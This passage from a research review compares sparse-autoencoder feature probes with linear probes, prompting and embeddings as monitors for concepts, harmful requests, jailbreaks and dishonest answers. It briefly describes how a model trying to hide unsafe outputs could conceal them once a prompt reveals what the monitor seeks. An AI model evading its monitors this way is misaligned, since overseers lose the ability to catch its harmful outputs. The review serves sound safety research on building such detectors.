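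GPT-4o-mini then wrote the positive examples by answering random instructions and including the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. The Gemma model wrote the negative examples by answering other instructions normally. The test set also contained hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For example, a test for river banks might include a text about a savings bank. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples.

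Each concept came from a feature's description, and that feature served as the concept's zero-label detector. Choosing it required no labels, and AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so only the evaluation used labels. The test doesn't cover the full procedure, because nobody had to search for a feature that matched the concept. Taking every concept from the dictionary's own descriptions should also favor the features.

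Wu and colleagues also tried using labels to choose the feature. They computed every feature's AUROC on the 144 training examples and kept the feature with the highest. The table gives average AUROCs on the test examples.

| Detector | Labels per concept | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
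| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Language model given the description | 0 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Feature chosen with labels | 144 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 144 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Feature chosen by description | 0 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

The feature chosen from its description did much worse than the probe, but choosing a different feature from the same dictionary closed about nine tenths of the gap. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a feature that could sort these texts, but it wasn't the one chosen from the description. If 144 labels count as few, this is good evidence for rung 1 but poor evidence for rung 0.

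The feature chosen from its description also did worse than a language model that read each text and rated how strongly the concept was present. The language model needs no labels either, so the feature's remaining advantage is that it takes less compute to run.

Some details of the design may exaggerate the gap. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the methods that used labels could partly learn to recognize which model wrote a text. The hard negatives limit this advantage, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. The feature chosen from its description had no training examples, so it could not learn such biases. The paper also says in one place that a text's score is the maximum of its token scores, and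 in another that it is the mean. Using the mean would put a feature that is active on a single word at a disadvantage.

The concepts in AxBench also differ greatly from intent and deception. They are things that a text contains, and GPT-4o-mini put them there on request. Harmful intent is harder to add this way because the words may not reveal it, and a text about lying need not be deceptive. A high AxBench score would therefore not have shown that features chosen by their descriptions can detect intent or deception. The low score is more informative, because detecting that a text mentions something should be easier than detecting either.

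Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which they found were skewed towards individual tokens and missed more abstract concepts.

### Whether descriptions are right

A feature's description can be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that, used alone as a probe, identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, even though its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They found it only because they had labels. An engineer searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it, and one searching for researchers would have chosen a feature that detects Italian things. Another of their features, described as being about strings of numbers and mathematical notation, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.782. In that case, the description may well be right and the correlation spurious.

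To measure how common bad descriptions are, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored the descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen features per dictionary. One of their measures, clarity, comes close to testing the zero-label procedure. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's strength on these with its strength on random natural text:

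$$\text{clarity} = \lvert 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1 \rvert.$$

A clarity of 0 means that the feature doesn't separate the two kinds of text at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Neuronpedia's descriptions averaged 0.43 for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.29 for one of about 65,000. These figures correspond to average AUROCs of at most 0.72 and 0.65, close to what described features scored in AxBench. The larger dictionaries did worse in both studies, although in AxBench they also belonged to a larger model. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe precisely.

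Many of the bad descriptions were close but not precise enough. For example, one feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". It would not activate on texts about trouser belts, so an engineer who chose it to detect belts would miss most of them. The feature may still be good at detecting the idiom.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports the same lack of precision in a different test. A language model predicted each feature's strength from its description, and these predictions replaced the real strengths inside the model being tested. The features came from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Without a statistical correction, replacing even 20% of the features made the model noticeably worse, mainly because of false positives. The descriptions were too general to show where a feature should stay inactive.

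Biology allows a stricter check, because databases record many of the facts that a description might refer to. For example, a feature described as active on the zinc-binding parts of a protein should be active unusually often at known zinc-binding sites. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this check to 17 features from a model of protein structure, all of which had already passed an interpretability test. The descriptions were right about the type of amino acid every time, but about its context in only 11 of 16 testable cases. The model that wrote the descriptions was given the highlighted amino acids but had to infer their context. If descriptions of language features fail in the same way, they will be least reliable for concepts such as intent, which depend more on context than on particular words.

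### Whether a feature is active on everything its description covers

A feature can be a poor detector even if its description is correct. Descriptions are based on examples that activate the feature, so they don't show which relevant texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

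They measured feature sensitivity on a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of about a million features. For each feature they tested, they collected 15 snippets that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activated it. They left out feature descriptions so that a low score would reflect the feature and not a badly worded description.

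Of the 1,347 features whose activity was easiest to predict from a description, all but 82 were active on more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those 82 were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were poor examples, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples of the same features.

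These results are encouraging for rung 0, since only 6% of the well-described features missed half or more of the new texts. But Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their 10,000 initial features, dropping those that were rarely active and those that often stopped activating when their example texts were shortened. A feature for an uncommon kind of attack could easily have been among those dropped. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, so a larger dictionary may contain a more specific feature for a concept, but that feature may miss more examples of the concept.

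An engineer who relies on a description can expect lower sensitivity than this, because the description may cover more than the examples did. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompt for GPT-4.1-mini, and the texts it generated were less likely to activate the feature. They think some descriptions were too general.

The "living room" task of Kantamneni and colleagues shows both the promise of the method and this weakness. One feature's description was about mentions of living rooms, so a search would have found it without labels. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English and not active at all on the French. An engineer could not have predicted this from the description.

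Small changes of wording can also deactivate a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that are active on a noun but become inactive when an adjective is added. These features tended to have only slightly worse description scores than those that stayed active, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature will stay active when the wording changes. The problem may be worse for deception, since features described as being about deception have stayed inactive on deceptive text, as a later section explains.

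### Better descriptions and groups of features

Better descriptions can fix some of these failures. Puri and colleagues raised average clarity in the smaller dictionary from 0.43 to 0.57 by improving the prompt and the preparation of the text samples. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, and a stronger describing model also helped. They developed the new prompt using their own scores, which may have inflated the results. Even a clarity of 0.61 corresponds to an average AUROC of at most about 0.81, well below what probes achieved in AxBench.

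Jiang and colleagues rewrote descriptions by showing a language model ten texts that activated a feature, with the active tokens marked, and ten that did not. They asked the model for the most specific property that the first group had and the second lacked. The inactive texts help rule out overly general descriptions. For example, "belt" would no longer fit if some of them were about trouser belts. The method still requires no concept labels. The new descriptions improved searches mainly on data similar to the texts used to write them, so writing descriptions from the kind of text the detector will see should work better.

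Human labels can also supply the descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They tested each match by steering, which means forcing the feature to a high strength while the model writes and checking whether the text turns to that topic. These features steered the model much better than randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia's descriptions. This supports the view that AxBench underrated the features, but part of the improvement came from selecting better ones, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their Neuronpedia descriptions. The method needs at least 50 posts with each tag, so it still requires labeling, but at an earlier stage. Success at steering also doesn't guarantee success at detection.

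The newest test close to rung 0 is a search experiment by Jiang and colleagues. For each of six collections of 10,000 texts, they wrote 30 to 50 queries describing properties such as a model expressing empathy or a story set in an oppressive world. For each query, their method finds features with similar descriptions, has a language model rank them by relevance, and scores every text by a weighted sum of the features' max-pooled strengths. A language model also judged which texts had the property.

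Relying almost entirely on the top-ranked feature worked poorly on all six collections. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that are "fine-grained and imprecise". Combining many features worked much better. The researchers compared this method with a search based on text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's overall meaning), after a language model had expanded each query into example phrases. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

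| Texts | Described features | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.361 | 0.412 |
| Model responses | 0.418 | 0.373 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.409 | 0.333 |
| Web and reference documents | 0.443 | 0.446 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| Short stories | 0.468 | 0.406 |

The features did best on properties that show in how a text is written rather than in its topic. For a query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the embeddings found texts that discussed repetition, while the features found repetitive texts. This is an advantage for some safety work, because a model's reply can be evasive or manipulative without mentioning evasion or manipulation.

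Jiang and colleagues used the relevance judgments to decide how heavily the top-ranked features should count, so the experiment was not entirely free of labels. It also tested ranking, which doesn't require a threshold. Like AxBench, it doesn't show how often a detector would be wrong if an engineer chose both the features and the threshold without labels. Some queries concerned safety, including one for prompts that try to trick a model into disabling its filters, but the averages don't show how well the method handled them. The features clearly did worse than the embeddings only on the collection of user prompts, which is where a detector of harmful intent would have to work. On average, about seven of the features' ten top-ranked prompts had the property in question, compared with about eight for the embeddings.

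## Comparisons with few, noisy or unbalanced labels

An engineer with some labels can use them to choose features instead of relying on the features' descriptions. The dictionary is then useful if a probe on the chosen features beats an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, especially when those labels are few or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, released in February 2025 and published at ICML that July. They expected the dictionary to help because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to overfit a small or noisy training set.

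### 113 datasets and the quiver test

In each of the 113 datasets, the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard for any probe, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average almost 2,000 examples.

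The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. Every probe used the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. The feature probes (rung 2 of the ladder) used the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean difference from each of three dictionaries, which had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. This made six feature probes per task. The probes on raw activations used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

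With so many methods, some feature probe will beat the others on some test set by luck. To avoid rewarding luck, Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow and the engineer has to choose one before seeing the test set. Let $P$ be the set of ordinary methods and $F$ the set of feature probes. From any set $S$, the engineer picks the method $p^*(S)$ with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labeled examples held back from training. The value of the feature probes is the change in the test score of the chosen method:

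$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P \cup F)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big).$$

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test, while a feature probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. An engineer who picks the method with the higher validation score chooses the feature probe and gets 0.87 on the test, rather than the 0.89 they would have gotten if logistic regression were the only option, so $\Delta$ is −0.02. Adding a method can therefore lower the test score if validation data overestimates how well that method performs.

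With up to 1,024 labels per task, a feature probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. This result is unsurprising with so many labels.

The quiver test puts feature probes at some disadvantage, because the six extra methods add six chances to overfit the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but feature probes also did worse in their direct comparison of test scores. The choice of layer may also matter, because a $k$-sparse probe at layer 20 will miss a concept that has a clean feature only at another layer, while an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related directions. Choosing the layer separately for each method would have been fairer, though it might not have changed the averages much.

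### Few labels

To simulate scarce data, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding feature probes did not meaningfully improve average performance across the datasets at any size, though results improved on some datasets and worsened on others.

This curve needs careful interpretation at the smallest training sizes. With two or three examples, none are left for validation, so the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the training examples. With 4 to 12, they repeatedly trained on all but two examples and validated on those two. Many methods then reached a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke such ties in favor of feature probes, starting with the smallest dictionary and the larger $k$. At the smallest sizes, the test therefore mostly measured the performance of probes that use 128 features from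 a dictionary of about 16,000. The curve didn't rise there, as it should have if these probes were a better choice than ordinary ones.

The result is weaker evidence about choosing a single feature with a few labels, which rung 1 requires, because the feature probes in this experiment always used at least 16 features. Choosing with so few labels is difficult because irrelevant features can match them by chance. Suppose 1,000 features are unrelated to the concept and each is active on a random half of all texts. With two positive and two negative examples, about 125 of these features will separate the four perfectly. With five of each, only about two will. Descriptions could help an engineer tell the right feature from the accidental ones, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not combine descriptions with small training sets.

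The two lead researchers had been more hopeful in an earlier blog post, originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* Across more than 60 datasets and all training sizes, feature probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time, and 35% with fewer than 34 examples. The researchers picked the best ordinary method by its test score, which favored the ordinary methods. But feature probes also lost by the widest margins on small training sets, so their higher win rate there did not mean a higher average score. A notice now at the top of the post describes the later results as "substantially more negative".

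In the post, feature probes tended to do better, relative to ordinary probes, on tasks that a single feature could already perform. The tendency was weak, but it fits the earlier counting argument and is what we would expect if a dictionary reduces the need for labels only where it contains a matching feature.

### Unbalanced labels

Harmful requests are rare, so an engineer may have far more negative examples than positive ones. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and used the same share in the test set. Feature probes did better on the validation data more often when the imbalance was extreme, but the average test score did not improve.

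For a rare kind of misuse, however, the engineer can get more negatives without giving up positives, because ordinary traffic supplies almost unlimited negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this case in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a large supply. The tasks were detecting spam emails with Gemma 2 9B, where the large supply was 1,750 negatives, and detecting dishonest answers on MASK with Llama 3.3 70B, where it was 340.

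For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, they gave almost no gain. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the benefit was unclear.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding ten or twenty times as many generally made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

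Neither method needs a dictionary. An engineer with ten examples of a rare misuse can improve an ordinary probe by adding harmless traffic to its training data, so a feature probe has to be compared with that improved probe.

### Wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues also flipped a random share of the training labels, from none to half. At half, the labels contain no information about the concept. The quiver test doesn't work here because the validation labels contain errors too, so they compared logistic regression with a single feature probe, trained on 128 features from the smallest dictionary, and tested both on correct labels. The feature probe did better on many individual datasets but worse on average.

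Subhash and Josh had reported the opposite in the blog post, where feature probes won on more than 40% of datasets with 30% of the labels flipped, and on more than 60% when more were flipped. The post used a dictionary of a million features, the top 100 of those features, and fewer datasets, and it isn't clear which of these differences reversed the result. Some of the largest wins were on detecting whether a text contains a certain phrase, for which the dictionary often has an exactly matching feature.

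Probes on dictionary features should be somewhat robust in such cases, because labels can change the weight a probe gives to a feature but not what activates the feature. A feature for ungrammatical text will still be active on an ungrammatical sentence labeled as grammatical, so it can also help find faulty labels, as a later section describes. A probe with 128 features loses much of this protection because it can combine them to fit the label errors.

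Random label flips are also easier to handle than the errors an engineer should expect in practice. If someone labels every request about hacking as harmful, a probe can learn that consistent mistake as if it were part of the concept. None of these experiments tested consistent labeling errors.

The results for few, unbalanced and wrong labels were similar on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with TopK SAEs from a different group, although feature probes clearly helped on a few datasets. Of eight SAE designs compared on Gemma 2 2B, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

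### New kinds of text

Kantamneni and colleagues prepared test sets with a distribution shift for eight of the tasks. Three switched from English to another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Feature probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

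The "living room" feature, whose AUROC fell from 0.99 on English to 0.64 on French, helps explain why. The main problem was that this feature is not active on the French phrase. The feature probe might also have relied on irrelevant features that happened to predict the label in English, so the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model rank the probe's top eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Dropping all but the most relevant one raised the AUROC on French by only 0.024. Of the eight, the feature that did best on French, at 0.65, had a description about laboratory equipment.

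Subhash and Josh found the same pattern with "control group". One feature detected the phrase perfectly in English but did not activate on its Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the SAEs' mostly English training data. A dictionary trained on more languages might not have this problem, but an engineer can't easily tell which other kinds of text the training data left out. Ordinary probes trained on the same English sentences did much better on the translations, so Gemma's activations must contain information about the phrase that is shared between languages.

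### Pooling and the dispute over baselines

All the results so far use activations from the last token. Bricken and colleagues, who found a slight advantage for feature probes on one dataset, used max-pooling across tokens instead. The choice matters for long texts, because a threat in the second sentence may have little effect on the final token's activation.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on a random sample of their datasets, with 128 features per probe. Last-token feature probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2% of datasets, and max-pooled feature probes beat them on 19.6%. But the max-pooled probes used every token, while the ordinary probes used only the last. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations as well, which seems fair but works poorly, because the maximum of a single raw activation dimension usually has no meaning, unlike a feature's maximum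 strength.

A better baseline is to let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to use. For a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the attention-pooled probe computes

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot x_u}}.$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, as in any linear probe, and the vector $q$ determines how much each token counts. Training fits both to the labels. Suppose a text has three tokens, with $v \cdot x_t$ equal to 0, 4 and 1, and $q \cdot x_t$ equal to 0, 3 and 0. The second token gets 91% of the weight and the text scores about 3.7, whereas a plain average would give 1.7. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally, and the probe becomes the mean-pooled linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline.

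When the researchers allowed this probe and used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions on both sides, the feature probes' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. The paper mentions 60 datasets but lists results for 46, and 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop therefore amounts to about five datasets.

The scores behind the percentages are more informative. Here are the AUROCs for five of the datasets on which the methods differed most clearly.

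| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | Feature probe, last token | Feature probe, max-pooled | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Digestive diseases in medical texts | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Neither entailment nor contradiction | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

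On the first four tasks, most of the feature probe's improvement comes from using all the tokens, and the attention-pooled probe gets a similar improvement without a dictionary. Max-pooling does badly on the last task, which requires judging how two sentences are related, presumably because the relation becomes clear only after the model has read both.

The attention-pooled probe has twice as many weights to learn as an ordinary linear probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not report how it performs with fewer labels. It could be a strong baseline with 1,000 labels and a weak one with 20. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, attention probes had lower AUROCs when there were few positives and many negatives. The pooled comparison is therefore evidence against feature probes when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when labels are scarce.

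### Evidence from GPT-4o

The most favorable evidence for feature probes from a large commercial model comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features. They trained the SAE on ordinary text and then on chat conversations, but not on data chosen for the detection tasks.

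Two of the four tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labeled. The third was to tell whether GPT-4o's answers to difficult factual questions were correct, and a language model that had the answer key supplied the labels. The fourth was to tell positive from negative movie reviews. Judging by the size of the test sets, the largest training sets had about 600 positive examples of harassment, 900 of violence and several thousand for each of the other tasks.

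The feature probes used max-pooling and the 1,000 features with the largest mean difference, which puts them on rung 2. They outperformed ordinary last-token probes trained on the same labels for harassment, violence and factual errors. At the largest training set size, harassment probes with as few as ten features were competitive. Last-token feature probes did much worse than pooled ones, and max-pooling the raw activations reduced performance. Both results agree with the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues.

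The exception was movie reviews, where max-pooled feature probes did worse than last-token probes when there were few labels. Tillman and Mossing think the last token already summarizes a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. A probe on the last token's feature values, taken before the SAE sets most of them to zero, was competitive with the ordinary probe. This suggests that pooling, rather than the dictionary, caused the problem.

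Tillman and Mossing also max-pooled these unsparsified values on other tasks, and the results were about as good as with the usual feature strengths. The feature probes' gain therefore did not come from setting most features to zero, and seems to come instead from having many useful directions and taking the highest value along each. An attention-pooled probe can learn to do something similar for one direction, but their comparison did not include one.

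Distribution shift was again a problem. Feature probes trained on English passages generalized worse to other languages than ordinary last-token probes did. The methods differed less when trained on single messages and tested on longer conversations.

### Asking the model

Tillman and Mossing also tested two methods that use what the language model has already learned about the concept. The simpler one, zero-shot prompting, needs no labeled examples. They showed GPT-4o each passage, asked whether it contained violence, and took the difference between the scores the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They then ranked the passages by this difference, so they could compute an AUROC as for any other detector.

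Prompted probing uses the same question but trains a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. The question causes the model to gather the relevant information at that position, and the probe is trained on labeled examples to extract it. This was the most label-efficient method overall. Its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when labels were few. With many labels, it performed about as well as a max-pooled feature probe.

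Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline on all tasks but one, though every kind of probe could beat it with enough labels. The probes were much better on factual errors, which suggests that GPT-4o's activations contain information about its mistakes that is missing from its answers. Adding up to 32 labeled examples to the prompt did not help, and it tended to make results worse on the moderation tasks.

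Zero-shot prompting can probably perform better than it did in these results, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. It is therefore a strong baseline for a feature probe with only a few labels, even though it uses no labels and no dictionary.

Prompting has drawbacks that feature probes avoid. It requires extra computation because the model has to process the passage again with the question added. Putting the question after the passage reduces this computation, since the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for several concepts. A prompt also reveals to the model what the monitor is looking for. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model trying to hide its unsafe outputs might conceal them when it sees the question, whereas a probe on the original activations gives it no such cue.

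Prompted probing on SAE features was not substantially better than either method alone. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the question in the prompt and max-pooling serve the same purpose, since both collect information spread over many tokens.

### Probes on the whole dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reported gains for feature probes, this time on rung 3. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. For each text, they summed each feature's strength over all tokens, then set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression on these values for the entire dictionary, using ordinary labeled training sets. The tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages.

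The best feature probes had F1 scores above 0.8 and beat both a classifier on word frequencies and an ordinary probe on the last token. In tests on toxic text that varied the share of training data used, probes on the whole dictionary scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for ordinary probes and 0.75 to 0.80 for probes on a few selected features. When probes were trained on one language and tested on another, the whole dictionary had the highest peak scores, but a small selection of features did better on average.

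The main criticism of Gallifant and colleagues' comparison, made by Kantamneni and colleagues, is that the feature probes could use every token while the ordinary probes could use only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues' own results show how much this difference can matter. They also replaced max-pooled strengths with zeros and ones, using the same cut-off, and the probes got worse. This was not an exact replication, because Gallifant and colleagues summed the strengths and kept the whole dictionary instead of 128 features. Gallifant and colleagues did strengthen the ordinary-probe baseline by taking the best result on each task before averaging.

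### Why the results differ

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examine the disagreement between Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that pooling alone can't explain it, because both groups tested pooling. The two groups differed in how they combined tokens, how many features they kept, which tasks they used and what they compared the feature probes with. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for a study that fixes the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort, and varies the other choices one at a time.

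Some of the apparent conflict between the positive and negative results comes from their different baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing, and Gallifant and colleagues all found that pooled features can beat an ordinary probe on the last token. Only Kantamneni and colleagues also compared pooled features with an ordinary probe that could learn from every token, and most of the advantage disappeared. The positive results therefore don't contradict the negative one, because they come from comparisons without that baseline.

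The size of the dictionary is a less likely explanation. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, dictionaries of 16,000 and a million features performed about equally well, though smaller ones did very slightly better. Performance improved with more active features per token and more features in the probe. Tillman and Mossing used 1,000 features and Gallifant and colleagues used all of them, so their probes may have been stronger than one limited to 128 features. Tillman and Mossing also trained their SAE on chat data, which may have suited their moderation tasks.

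The difference in tasks probably matters more. Passages in the moderation set are often hundreds of tokens long, and the violence in them may take up only one sentence. Many of the 113 datasets have short texts whose last token already contains the information the probe needs. Max-pooling can help a lot with the long passages but little with the short texts, as the results on movie reviews and sentence relations show. A misuse detector will usually process long texts, so the average over the 113 datasets may understate how well both pooled features and the attention-pooled probe would work for that purpose.

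### How many labels a dictionary saves

Most of these studies compare scores at the same number of labels. To measure how many labels a dictionary saves, one has to compare the numbers of labels needed for the same score. If an ordinary probe needs $N_p(a)$ labels to reach an AUROC of $a$ and a feature probe needs $N_f(a)$, the dictionary reduces the number of labels by a factor of

$$\frac{N_p(a)}{N_f(a)}.$$

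If a feature probe with 50 labels matches an ordinary probe with 200, the features reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of four. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe the benefit of machine-written examples in roughly this way, as equivalent to doubling the real ones. The main comparisons of feature probes don't report such a factor, but their results indicate whether it is above or below one.

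For last-token probes, the small-sample curve from Kantamneni and colleagues shows no sign that dictionary features save labels on average at any size between 2 and 1,024 labels. On GPT-4o, max-pooled features saved labels on moderation and factual errors compared with a last-token probe, but increased the number needed on movie reviews when labels were few. Prompted probing generally saved more labels than the dictionary did, and it didn't require training an SAE first.

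A newer kind of SAE may do better with few labels. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation of a whole passage instead of on single tokens. One version had to predict the average activation of a neighboring passage, which should favor features for a text's subject over those for its wording. With 1 to 256 labels per class, this version outperformed SAEs trained on single tokens at sorting scientific papers into eight fields. That comparison was between SAE designs, so it doesn't show that any of them needs fewer labels than an ordinary probe.

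Dictionary features would most plausibly save labels when a single feature matches the target concept and an engineer can identify it with a handful of labels, but none of these experiments tested that directly. The closest evidence is still AxBench, where a single feature chosen with 144 labels did slightly worse than an ordinary probe trained on the same labels.

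## Detecting harmful intent

A detector of harmful requests that takes little compute would be useful immediately, but harmful intent is hard to detect with dictionary features because the words of a request may not reveal it. Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind built such detectors from SAE features, and several researchers have since run similar comparisons. They all trained their feature probes on labeled data, usually thousands of examples.

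### Bioweapons prompts

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first encouraging result in October 2024 and asked readers to treat it as preliminary. They trained two logistic regressions on the same labeled synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. One used feature strengths, and the other used raw activations from the same middle layer. The feature classifier could use the whole dictionary, which puts it on rung 3 of the ladder.

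The experiments used a small model with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had a dictionary of a million features. With max-pooling, features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic test prompts. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The second result matters more to engineers because their detectors will have to handle real users' prompts.

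The feature classifier had its clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw classifier. In one example, a student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw classifier's label changed when the question was written in text-message shorthand instead of full words, while the feature classifier labeled both versions harmless.

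This seems to conflict with the "living room" feature, which was not active on French. The training data may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. For the translation test, Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology text. A dictionary with that much capacity for one subject may learn features that respond to the subject in any language, whereas a general dictionary may have only an English feature for a common phrase.

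Adding biology text to the dictionary's training data improved the feature classifier on every dataset except the human-written one. The extra text needs no labels, but the engineer has to know what the detector is for before training the dictionary, so the dictionary is no longer ready-made.

The dictionary also missed some relevant information. Where features did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues trained a second classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Adding this classifier's prediction to the features closed the gap. Surprisingly, a classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as one trained on either the features or the raw activations. The researchers suspect that the SAE's sparsity penalty makes it underestimate feature strengths, which leaves a little of every feature in the residual.

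They concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline, and may be preferable when accuracy matters more than being able to interpret the classifier.

### A near-perfect linear probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the results of a stricter test in March 2025. They hoped that a probe limited to a few features would beat an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt, though they didn't expect it to do so on familiar ones. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, which let it pick up faint spurious correlations. They reasoned that a probe with only a few features would have to rely on the main concepts involved, such as danger or violence.

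The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The shifted test set came from other sources, including AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a collection of prompts that sound toxic but aren't. Smith and colleagues also added jailbreaks and wrapped some harmful requests in harmless tasks, using different kinds of each in the two sets. For example, the word-counting task appeared only in training, and the task of repeating the text in capitals appeared only in the test. When they had both weaker and stronger jailbreaks of a similar type, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. This gave them 4,046 labeled prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the shifted test.

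An ordinary linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. This robustness surprised the researchers.

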